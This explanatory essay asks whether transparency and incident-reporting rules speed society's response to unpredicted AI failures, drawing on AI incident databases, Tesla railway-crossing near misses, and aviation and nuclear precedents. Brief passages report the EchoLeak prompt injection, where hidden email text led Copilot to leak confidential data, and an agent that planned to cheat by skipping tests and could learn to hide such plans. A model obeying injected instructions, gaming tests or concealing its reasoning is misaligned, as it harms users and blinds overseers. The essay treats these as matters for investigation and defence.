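# Can transparency requirements help society respond when AI systems fail in ways their developers did not predict?

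## What are unpredicted AI failures, and what can be disclosed about them?

A transparency requirement is a legal duty to give specified information to the public, a regulator or another named recipient. Governments have long imposed such duties on airlines, drug makers and nuclear plants, and in the 2020s some began imposing them on AI developers. Supporters argue that AI systems sometimes fail in ways their developers did not predict, and that outsiders could spot, explain or fix these failures sooner if they knew more about how the developers built and tested the systems. Whether disclosure helps in this way depends largely on what kind of surprise the failure was, what information about it exists, and who gets to see it.

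### Why a trained model can surprise its maker

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when it misbehaves they can usually trace the fault to an instruction and rewrite it. The developers of a modern AI model write the training procedure and choose the data, but they do not write the model's behaviour. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers. The training procedure runs enormous amounts of text through the network and makes repeated small adjustments to the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. In a later stage, the developer rewards answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly, and the same process of adjustment makes the rewarded behaviour more common.

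Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the model's score, which may differ from what the developer intended. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training pushes the model to agree with people, even when they are wrong, though nobody at the company chose this. The finished model has no line where an engineer could look up this tendency. She can print every number in the network and still not know how the model will respond to a request that nobody has tried.

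So developers test. They run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and they hire red teams, people who try to make the system misbehave. The limits of this are fairly obvious once stated. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, such assessments check a system against failures that someone anticipated, under controlled conditions, while release brings unforeseen uses, deliberate attacks and behaviour that emerges without anyone having planned for it. (That slightly undersells red teams, who do stumble on things nobody had listed. But somebody still has to try the right input and recognise the result as a problem.)

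An unpredicted failure, then, is harmful or unwanted behaviour of an AI system that its developer neither expected nor tested for.

### What the developer knew

Sometimes nobody imagined the failure, so no test for it exists and the developer has no result to publish. Disclosure before release can then do little, unless an outsider with a different background reads the list of tests and notices a gap. Most of the benefit has to come after the behaviour first appears, when someone reports it, someone else connects that report with a similar one, and investigators use a description of the training to decide where to start looking.

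In other cases someone at the company did imagine the failure but judged it too unlikely to test at length or to hold up the release. Outsiders can check the reasons for that judgement if they can read them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a reporting scheme based on this idea. Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models), the developer would write a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat to national security, made up of specific claims with evidence for each. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technical user without security expertise to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a realistic setting. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, whether or not it hurt anyone, and the developer would have to notify a government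 agency within 24 hours. For example, the developer would have to report a hobbyist finding and exploiting such a vulnerability with the model's help.

The scheme suits failures that somebody considered and dismissed. It is less clear how well it would catch failures nobody imagined, since they may not affect any claim the developer wrote down. Very general claims ("the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk") would catch more of these failures, but people would argue more about what weakens the claim.

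A failure can also surprise everyone except the few people who have already seen it. A tester may log some odd behaviour but take it for a minor glitch, so the managers who decide on the release never hear of it. Or the managers may hear of it but not tell customers. Strictly speaking, the developer had the information all along, and the failure was unpredicted only by the people who hadn't been told. A transparency requirement seems easiest to apply in this case, because the information already exists and only has to be passed on. That still depends on the person who saw the behaviour recognising that the rules cover it.

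When an AI system first fails, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company overlooked a warning or no one could have predicted the failure. A company that overlooked a warning has an incentive to say that no one could have known. Dated documents from before the release are one of the few ways to check this claim, because they record what the company tested and what it considered unlikely.

### What counts as an incident

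People who collect AI failures disagree about whether a failure has to hurt someone to count. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that Sean McGregor started, gathers cases in which deployed systems "produced unexpected outcomes in the real world" so that other developers can avoid similar mistakes. Its editors follow the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played a part.

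The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, draws the line at actual harm. In the definition that Perset and Aranda (2024) set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health
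- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is an AI hazard. Perset and Aranda place near misses explicitly among the hazards.

In August 2026, a Tesla running the newest version of the company's Full Self-Driving software failed to stop at a railway crossing with flashing lights while a train was coming, as Electrek reported in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026). The driver, motoring journalist Lei Xing, posted dashcam footage and said the train would have hit him "had I not braked". Nobody was hurt and Electrek mentions no damage, so this is a hazard under the OECD's text.

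The AI Incident Database would probably count it as an incident. Atherton and McGregor accept a near harm if the system helped set off events that could readily have ended in harm and something independent of the system stopped them. A factory robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked. Xing hitting the brake resembles the worker cutting the power. Atherton and McGregor also write that "a narrowly avoided collision may qualify", so the case likely counts even though the driver could be considered part of the system. Tesla tells drivers to supervise the software at all times, and Atherton and McGregor allow an "AI system" to include its human operators.

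The two definitions agree again when an event causes damage. In a letter to the US road-safety regulator, Senator Markey's office described another Tesla that skidded off the road near an oncoming train and hit the crossing gate. If the gate or the car was damaged, that was an incident under both definitions.

The OECD applies its own definition loosely in its records. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news stories, which language models sort into incidents and hazards, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The entry on the railway crossings, the OECD's *Tesla FSD AI Failures Lead to Near-Train Collisions and Unsafe Driving Behavior* (2026), is labelled "AI Incident". That may be fair, since it covers several events and mentions "near collisions or actual collisions". The label is harder to defend for an older entry, the OECD's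 *Tesla FSD Beta Malfunction Nearly Causes Crashes During Journalist's Test Drive* (2023), which covers two near-crashes and no collision. The machine-written explanation calls it an incident because the harm "is materialized as near crashes". This loose labelling may distort comparisons of totals between the two collections, or even within the OECD's.

Below, "incident" means an event in which an AI system caused harm or contributed to it, and "near miss" means an event that could have caused harm but did not. Legislators have mostly written narrower definitions, usually limited to serious harm. The distinction matters for unpredicted failures because a near miss can expose the same fault as a crash, but earlier. Xing's case was at least the third in 2026 in which Electrek had documented the software driving toward a train. By then, people who followed the reports would not have been surprised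 by the failure.

Both collections probably miss failures that someone saw inside a company and did not disclose. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors confined to testing. The OECD's definition of a hazard is broad enough to include them, but its monitor relies on news reports, and the OECD acknowledges that it probably captures only a subset of what happens.

### What developers can disclose, and to whom

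Developers can disclose how they trained a model, including what data they used, what behaviour they rewarded and what they changed between versions. They can also disclose evaluation results, meaning which tests they ran, under what conditions, and what they found. Both often appear in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its evaluations, limits and safeguards. After something goes wrong, developers can also file an incident report, a structured account of an incident or near miss for a named recipient.

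An incident report on the railway crossing failure would give the software version, the place, and what the car did when the lights began to flash, but that alone would not explain much. Evaluation results could show whether Tesla had tested the software on such crossings and how it had performed. Details of the training data could show whether it included enough crossings for the system to learn what flashing lights mean.

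Opinions differ on how much of this belongs in the incident report. Sidhu and colleagues compared reporting templates from the European Commission, the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. All the templates cover when the event happened, which system was involved, what caused it and what harm followed. The Commission's template mostly identifies the product and its version and leaves definitive causes for a later report. The Georgetown proposal calls for system cards and datasheets (descriptions of the training data) to be attached. Sidhu and colleagues trace these differences to a disagreement about whether a report should explain a failure or only flag it for investigation.

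Who receives the information is a separate choice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats it as one of seven dimensions of a reporting system. Others include the reporter's anonymity and what happens after a report comes in. Four recipients matter most.

The public is the widest audience, and includes researchers and journalists who may notice problems that others missed, as well as competitors and would-be attackers. A regulator can receive and act on information that a company would never publish. Under confidential reporting, the receiving body may use the information but does not publish the reporter's identity or secrets. Ortega would also let the agency examine the system itself, then require all relevant developers to adopt the resulting improvements.

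Telling other developers about a failure is useful because they often use similar data and methods, so they may have the same flaw without knowing it. When publicity would help attackers, coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix the flaw, then telling the public later.

The people affected need to know only that an AI system had a part in what happened to them and what they can do about it. They can also provide information about failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the production incidents. Some harms are so thinly spread that the developer may never learn of them unless those affected report them.

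### The stages of a response

Somebody first has to notice that something went wrong. At a railway crossing, people notice in about a second, but elsewhere detection takes monitoring. In the best case, it works as it did in an incident that AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, described in 2026, when staff were reviewing an AI agent's activity within minutes of an alarm about data leaving a testing system. Near misses are easier to overlook. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring them in AI, although mature high-risk industries do so routinely.

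Attribution means establishing which system caused the event. For example, a dashcam video cannot fully establish whether Full Self-Driving was switched on, or which version was running, but the car's logs might. Attribution is harder when one company's product runs on another company's model in a third company's data centre, because each company holds only some of the evidence.

Learned behaviour causes the most trouble in diagnosis, which means establishing why the system behaved as it did. Ortega noted in 2025 that tools for inspecting a model's internals could not reliably explain a given output. He therefore expects investigators mainly to test inputs and observe what the system does, with some access to the internals to speed up the work.

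Developers often have to contain a failure before anyone knows its cause. They can limit the damage by switching off a feature, withdrawing a model or warning users. Correcting the failure means addressing its cause, through retraining or new safeguards, and then checking that the fix worked. This check is difficult with a trained model because the unwanted behaviour may disappear in the situations the developer tests but persist in others.

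The last is learning by others, in which other developers change their systems before they suffer the same failure. The AI Incident Database was created to make this happen, but there is little evidence so far that it has done so. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and the 4,743 reports attached to them, mostly from the news and trade press. They agree with critics that such reports generally lack the technical detail a developer would need to avoid repeating the mistake. The database's editors had tried to fill this gap by inviting the responsible companies to respond, but companies had done so for only 5.8% of new incidents.

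Richards and colleagues point to one case that went differently. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, a researcher named Macrae identified twenty-four sources of risk, technical and organisational, that later projects could guard against. He worked from the published findings of official investigators, which don't exist for most incidents in the database.

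## How could disclosure speed up the response?

Supporters of disclosure want more people to be able to learn from AI failures as Macrae did. When an AI system fails, the people who have to respond often lack information that someone else has. For example, a user who sees odd behaviour can't look at the training data, and the developer, who can, may never hear from the user.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share safety information with governments, each other and independent experts. The aim is to raise awareness of new risks, push developers towards safer practices, and give policymakers the information they need to regulate sensibly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the report of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice, makes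 a similar case. Both argue from mechanisms and from the history of other industries, and neither measures how much time disclosure saves. This section therefore examines the mechanisms one stage at a time.

### Noticing that something is wrong

An automated monitor tracks what somebody decided to measure, such as failed requests or slow replies, so it can easily miss a fluent answer that is wrong. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Part of the gap reflects the immaturity of the AI services, 45.9% of which were still in development or preview. Microsoft had also adapted many of the monitors from tools meant for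 other kinds of software.

The 38.3% figure gives only limited support to the case for disclosure. "People" here includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers. Most of the serious incidents were slowdowns, outages and failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output or a faulty content filter. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of surprising model behaviour that outsiders caught. It does show that monitors miss a lot even at a company with plenty of money and engineers, which is a good reason to give people somewhere to report problems.

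Customers' reports also need to contain information that helps engineers investigate. Chen and colleagues found that Microsoft resolved monitor-reported incidents faster, partly because the alert often came with diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide. A customer who writes "it gave me a weird answer" supplies neither. If the product shows its model version and lets the customer attach the conversation, the complaint is much easier to investigate.

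Incident reporting is useful for unpredicted failures mainly because nobody has to know the cause in advance. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a regulator can ask for reports of material harm to life, property or finances without listing every way that AI might cause it. They also advise starting with a small, tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have made useful reports hard to find. Rules can follow both recommendations by defining the harms narrowly and covering any cause. A failure that caused a new kind of harm would still fall outside the rules at first, so Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to review the criteria often.

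Outsiders who spot a gap in a developer's published tests can also try the missing cases themselves, before anyone is hurt. Bommasani and colleagues emphasise the number, variety and independence of people willing to do such testing. However, many companies' terms of service forbid it. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for independent testers.

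### Recognising a pattern

A single failure can look like a fluke, even to someone who notices it. Pooling reports should help, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

In an invented example, five companies run systems that share one hidden flaw, and each company sees one case of it every 10 weeks on average. Recognising the pattern takes three cases. A company that knows only about its own cases needs 30 weeks on average to recognise it. If all five companies pool every case, they see one every 2 weeks on average and recognise the pattern after an average of 6 weeks.

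If the companies report only 20% of their cases, the pool receives one report every 10 weeks and recognition takes 30 weeks, the same as for a company on its own. At 10%, it takes 60 weeks, twice as long. If *n* companies each see a case every *T* weeks and report a share *p* of them, a pool that needs *k* cases takes *kT*/(*np*) weeks on average. Pooling is faster than a single company working alone only when *p* is greater than 1/*n*. With twenty companies, that threshold is 5%.

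Filing reports also takes time. Sidhu and colleagues note that California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A 15-day delay adds about 2 weeks to each of the pool's figures, so the companies would have to report about 22% of cases, rather than 20%, to break even. In this example, missing reports cause far more delay than slow ones.

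Average number of weeks until someone recognises the flaw (invented figures):

| Share of cases reported | Pool that sees only the reports | The same pool with a 15-day filing delay | Company that adds the others' reports to its own cases (no delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 8.1 | 6 |
| 20% | 30 | 32.1 | 16.7 |
| 10% | 60 | 62.1 | 21.4 |

The last column shows why it matters who can read the pool. A regulator may see only what companies file, but a company that receives the others' reports also knows about its own unreported cases, so it can't be slower than it would have been alone, however little the others report. This supports the reciprocity rule that Kolt and colleagues propose, under which developers who contribute safety information also receive it.

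A simpler alternative to pooling every case is for the first company that sees three cases to warn the others immediately. Any particular company waits an average of 30 weeks for its third case, but the first of the five to reach three does so after about 13 weeks on average, so all five would know by then. A regulator's pool would be faster only if companies reported more than about 45% of their cases. However, the first company would have to be willing to tell its rivals about an embarrassing flaw.

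This assumes that cases occur independently at a steady rate, that all five companies share one flaw, and that readers can tell when two reports describe the same problem. If a software update caused many cases at once, a single company might see three within days, and pooling would save less time. A shared flaw is at least plausible, because research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) written for one language model also worked on many others.

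The most doubtful assumption is that readers can recognise the relevant reports. Chen and colleagues found that an unexpected output could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or misuse. If readers fail to recognise half of the relevant reports, the effect is the same as if companies had filed half as many.

Pooled counts are also a poor guide to which company has the worst system. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that raw counts can't distinguish a more harmful system from a more widely used one. To correct for this, the recipient needs usage figures, which developers have been reluctant to publish. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on openness, and their average score for information about their models' use and effects after release was 15%.

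### Tracing the failure to a system

People often use a model without knowing it, because another company has built it into a product. They can then report what the product did, but not which model was responsible.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that every incident report give the exact version of the model and of the system around it. Investigators could then group incidents that come from the same system. The proposal concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through actions such as browsing the web, buying goods or running code. An agent's tools can also fail, so the report should name each tool and its version too.

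Some of the evidence belongs to the user. If an agent works in the user's own browser, the developer may not know which accounts and permissions the user gave it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer these details, as many software companies already do after a crash.

### Working out why it happened

Attribution narrows the search to one system, but diagnosis requires much more information. Ezell and colleagues borrow their approach from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from the final mistake back to the organisation. They sort the causes of AI agent failures into three groups.

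- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the scaffolding (ordinary code that connects the model to users and tools).
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular situation, meaning the task, the tools and the information available. A customer-service agent may give generic advice because a limit on requests stopped it from looking up the customer's orders.
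- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term only as a label for behaviour and don't assume that agents think as humans do.

They illustrate the cognitive errors with a coding agent that has to add card payments to a website. The agent might overlook existing code and plan to write it again. It might not understand that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly. It might choose to build its own form for card details when the payment company offers a safer one. Or it might write otherwise correct code but leave out error handling.

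Cognitive errors are the immediate cause of the harm, but they result from system and contextual factors. An investigator who concludes only that "the agent misunderstood" still doesn't know what to fix.

Different records help test each explanation. The user's request and the web pages or emails that the agent read can reveal contextual factors. The system prompt, the scaffolding's logs and the list of recent changes can reveal system factors. For cognitive errors, investigators mainly need the agent's answers, actions and reasoning trace (the working that many models write out before they act). Details of the training can suggest where to look. If the developer used human ratings, for instance, investigators might check whether the ratings were biased or somebody had tampered with them.

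EchoLeak, a vulnerability that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows how much outsiders can learn from public information. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that the malicious text had come through the inbox, and that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to block the instructions coming in or the data going out.

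They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The remedy probably depends on which happened. A model that mistakes an attacker's text for the user's needs a better way to tell who wrote what, while a model that knowingly complies needs training to refuse. To settle the question, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace. They would also need Microsoft's records of how it had changed its defences, so that they could judge whether the patch dealt with the cause or only blocked one version of the attack.

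Much of this material is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to contain redacted logs and basic technical details, and developers to keep the complete records in case investigators ask for them. After a serious incident, investigators might also need secure access to the model to rerun the event.

Developers can disclose only the logs they still have. In 2025, Anthropic by default kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies, and some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. In the invented example, a company on its own would see its first and third cases 20 weeks apart on average. Under a 30-day default, the first case's logs would be deleted well before the third case appeared, unless someone had thought them worth saving. Full pooling would shorten the gap to 4 weeks,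 but the filing delay alone would push the total past 30 days. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend the user's money.

Reasoning traces also need some caution because they don't always match how the model reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. Researchers also found that penalising a model for writing such plans can teach it to hide them. Investigators should therefore ask how the developer trained the model before they trust a trace that shows no plan to cheat.

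### Containing the failure and warning others

Bugs caused 21.5% of Microsoft's serious AI incidents, but engineers changed the code in only 7.6% of incidents, since other remedies were usually quicker. In another 15.2%, they went back to an earlier version of the software or its settings, which mostly required knowing what had changed recently. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can do the same only if the developer tells it about changes and keeps the old version available.

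Chen and colleagues also found that engineers resolved incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide. This is some evidence that written knowledge from earlier failures saves time, but it comes from one company. The guides may also have been written mainly for familiar problems, which would have been easier to fix anyway.

Other companies need a warning they can use. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of an image model that readily produces sexual images of children. The suppliers of its training data should check whether they hold real abuse images, and companies that use the model should check whether their own products can produce such images. The researchers argue that someone needs to build a system to warn everyone who may have to act, since a report to the developer alone won't reach them.

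Kolt and colleagues propose that governments receive everything, including details of data, computing power and training methods. Other developers and independent experts would receive only test results, incident descriptions and information about safeguards. An incident report sent to a competitor would therefore leave out how the developer had trained the model.

This protects trade secrets, but it also withholds many of the system factors that could explain the failure. A competitor could still test its own model for the same behaviour, which may be enough to protect its users. To learn which training choice to avoid, though, it would have to rely on a government agency to identify that choice and share the finding. Kolt and colleagues admit that the boundary between safety information and trade secrets is blurry, because a method for making a model safer can also add to its commercial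 value.

### Changing what developers do beforehand

Supporters also expect disclosure to change how developers behave before anything goes wrong. Kolt and colleagues argue that a company that must report its safety results is less likely to rush to release a model, because outsiders can check its claims and compare it with more careful competitors. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top" if companies disclose their safety measures and independent testers verify them.

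A company that expects to have to explain its next failure has a reason to keep logs, record changes and decide in advance who handles complaints. It would then have the records ready when an investigator asked for them, which could shorten the response.

However, Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may avoid rigorous safety testing if they must disclose the results. A company can't disclose a worrying result that it never obtained. Requiring certain tests as well would reduce this problem, but only for failures that regulators had thought of.

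As another incentive, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tests its model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This would reward testing, but it suits unpredicted failures badly because it could excuse the developer from reporting failures that its tests missed.

Bommasani and colleagues point to tobacco companies, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly encouraged doubt, and to ExxonMobil, whose researchers projected global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative. A duty to disclose could have helped because the companies already had the information, so these cases are weak evidence about failures that nobody imagined. Publication alone may not be enough either, since independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s and the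 tobacco industry still managed to confuse the public. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want independent checks on what companies disclose.

### What the argument assumes

Disclosure can bring more observers and give them better information, but someone still has to notice a failure before it can be reported. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the warning signs may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the developers of other products. Each may see too little to realise that anything is wrong.

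Whoever notices a failure must then report it. Companies have reasons not to, including embarrassment, lawsuits and the fear that competitors will stay silent. A legal duty to report helps with the fear about competitors but doesn't guarantee compliance, which has been low even for mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting the liability that companies incur by reporting, and punishing those that misreport. Employees could report some of what companies don't, but whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

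Finally, the recipient has to understand the report and be able to act on it. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to have secure systems, technical expertise, legal authority and independence, and expect governments to need time to build this capacity. Ezell and colleagues worry that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth. Reading the reports is also expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost a US agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably exceed the cost. If an agency in the invented example received every case but took 24 weeks to read the reports and warn the companies, the companies would hear about the flaw in week 30, which is when an average company would have found it on its own.

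## What did incident reporting do for aviation and nuclear power?

In the 1970s, the US aviation and nuclear industries each had an accident that repeated an earlier near miss. Another airline crew had survived the same misunderstanding near the same mountain, and operators at another nuclear plant had made the same mistake when the same kind of valve stuck open. Other people knew about both near misses, but no useful warning reached the crew or the operators who later had the accidents. Both industries then built reporting systems that many people now treat as models, though it is hard to establish how much those systems achieved.

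### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and turbulence. It was still 44 nautical miles away, at 7,000 feet, when the controller cleared the crew for the approach. The captain took this to mean that they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet. The aircraft hit Mount Weather about 25 nautical miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

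The crew's chart showed the approach in two drawings. The view from above gave a minimum of 3,400 feet as far as a point called Round Hill, about 18 nautical miles out. The side view covered only the last six miles and gave 1,800 feet. The captain did notice the higher figure. In the cockpit recording, which the NTSB's *CFIT, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, N54328, Berryville, Virginia* (1974) describes in detail, he read it out from "this dumb sheet" and then decided that the clearance overrode it. The controller, meanwhile, expected the crew to follow the chart. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates US transport accidents. CFIT stands for "controlled flight into terrain", in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground.)

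About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, descending to 1,800 feet before Round Hill, but had landed safely. The NTSB didn't name the airline, but the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* identifies it as United. (The FAA, or Federal Aviation Administration, regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control.) The crew reported the mistake through a program United had started in January 1974, which let pilots report safety problems anonymously and promised not to punish them.

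In response to the report, a United representative contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles and came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles out and would watch the flights on radar if they had time. United also reviewed the chart with several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. It therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA, and sent its own crews a notice explaining that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

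Each of these steps was reasonable, but none protected TWA's passengers. Even if the tower agreed to the 30-mile limit, TWA 514 got its clearance at 44 miles. The pilots United consulted may have read the chart correctly because they were studying it calmly, rather than flying through turbulence to an airport they hadn't planned to use. United's notice corrected the assumption that the TWA captain made, but it went only to United's pilots. The FAA concedes that wider distribution might have prevented the crash. That seems fair, though the captain had already found a reason to dismiss one warning.

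The FAA had also received warnings from the US Air Force and TWA itself that pilots might misread the phrase "cleared for the approach". At the public hearing, FAA witnesses said they hadn't known of any potential misunderstanding. The NTSB rejected this and found that the agency's failure to act on a problem it had known about for several years contributed to the crash.

Other people may have known of the danger and not reported it. The FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report unsafe instrument procedures around airports, and witnesses said fear of punishment stopped people from reporting hazards.

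### Three Mile Island

Nuclear plants, by contrast, already had a legal duty to report. In 1979, a task force at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) noted that power plants sent the agency more than 3,000 event reports a year, about a fifth of which required notification within 24 hours. The total comes to eight or nine reports a day, which a national regulator ought to be able to read.

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at one of the reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The operators worried that the system was filling up, so they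 cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The reactor was still losing water, and its core overheated and suffered severe damage. Little radiation reached the public, but the accident was expected to cost at least a billion dollars.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded in 1979 that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

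Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had made much the same mistake in September 1977. The relief valve stuck open, the water level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious happened. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that fuel damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" at full power.

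Both the manufacturer and the NRC investigated. Several people then spotted the danger, but none of them managed to get a warning to the companies that ran the plants, as the President's Commission found:

| When | Who raised the problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 1978 | An NRC official | The NRC did not notify the plants |
| About February 1978 | A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | The company issued no new instructions |
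| April 1978 | An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company | Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and did not warn its customers |
| 1978 to March 1979 | An NRC inspector | After about five months without success, he went to two of the agency's commissioners, a week before the accident |

The NRC published a description of the Davis-Besse incident, but it filed the incident under "valve malfunction" and left out the operators' interruption of the emergency cooling. A plant manager who read the description would have had reason to check the valves, but not to check whether the operators understood what a rising water level could mean.

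The NRC's categories also drew attention away from the valve. The NRC concentrated its reviews on equipment it classed as "safety-related". It left both the relief valve at Three Mile Island and the backup valve behind it out of this class, in each case because the other valve was there. The company that ran the plant didn't require its staff to report and track problems with equipment outside the class.

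Even an accurate notice might not have reached the operators in time. At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened the reports from other plants. A summary sometimes took months to reach the training department, where the person responsible often took several more months to read it. The department held one two-hour class a year on what had happened at other plants.

The same valve had also stuck open at the plant itself a year earlier. The plant reported the problem and tried to fix it by installing the indicator light that later misled its operators. The light showed what the controls had ordered the valve to do, rather than what it had done.

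The President's Commission found that the NRC had no systematic way of looking for danger signs in the reports it received and relied on individual staff to remember earlier events. Plant owners and manufacturers also had a financial reason to keep problems to themselves, since reporting them could lead to stricter rules. Two months before the accident, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office had criticised the NRC in *Reporting Unscheduled Events at Commercial Nuclear Facilities* and told it to improve how it assessed the reports.

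Three Mile Island surprised its operators, but it shouldn't have surprised the industry. Besides the warnings after Davis-Besse, a 1974 government study had found that small leaks were much more likely than the huge pipe breaks the NRC concentrated on. Like TWA 514, the accident is therefore good evidence about what happens when warnings don't reach the right people. It is much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has imagined, at least until they have happened once.

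### What the industries built afterwards

The FAA announced a voluntary reporting programme in May 1975, and in August NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, agreed to run it. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), began work in April 1976. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots have good reason to be careful what they tell it. The reports go instead to NASA, which does not have that power. The FAA pays for the system, promises not to use the reports for enforcement, and grants limited immunity from penalties. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

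The system handled more than 338,000 reports in its first 20 years without breaching any reporter's confidentiality, according to *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), an article in CALLBACK, the system's own monthly bulletin. Its staff had issued more than 2,500 alerts, roughly one for every 135 reports, including recent ones about a faulty autopilot part in a Boeing 747 and ambiguous taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport. Staff could still find the other reports when a similar problem came up, and they had answered more than 4,800 requests for database searches.

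Pilots filed most of the reports. In March 1996, airline pilots filed 1,815 of the 2,568 reports, and private and other non-airline pilots filed 637. Controllers filed only 83, even though the system grew out of a misunderstanding between pilots and a controller. Mechanics, cabin crew, the military and everyone else filed the remaining 33. A confidential system can make reporting safer, but it still depends on who is in the habit of reporting.

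ASRS might have saved TWA 514, but only if somebody had read United's report, seen why it mattered and warned other airlines within about six weeks. The incident could easily have looked like one crew's mistake, since the crew had landed safely and other pilots read the chart correctly.

The NTSB can investigate an accident without waiting for anyone to volunteer information. After the TWA crash, its investigators analysed the flight recorders, reviewed how controllers had handled other aircraft that day, and questioned FAA staff in public. They could also criticise the FAA, which would have been harder for the FAA's own investigators. The NTSB also published a dissent by two of its members. Some researchers have since proposed a similar investigation body for AI.

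However, the NTSB can only recommend changes. Before the crash, it had recommended that the FAA use the altitude data in its newer radar system to help keep aircraft from flying into the ground. The FAA did not add an automatic altitude warning for controllers until after the crash.

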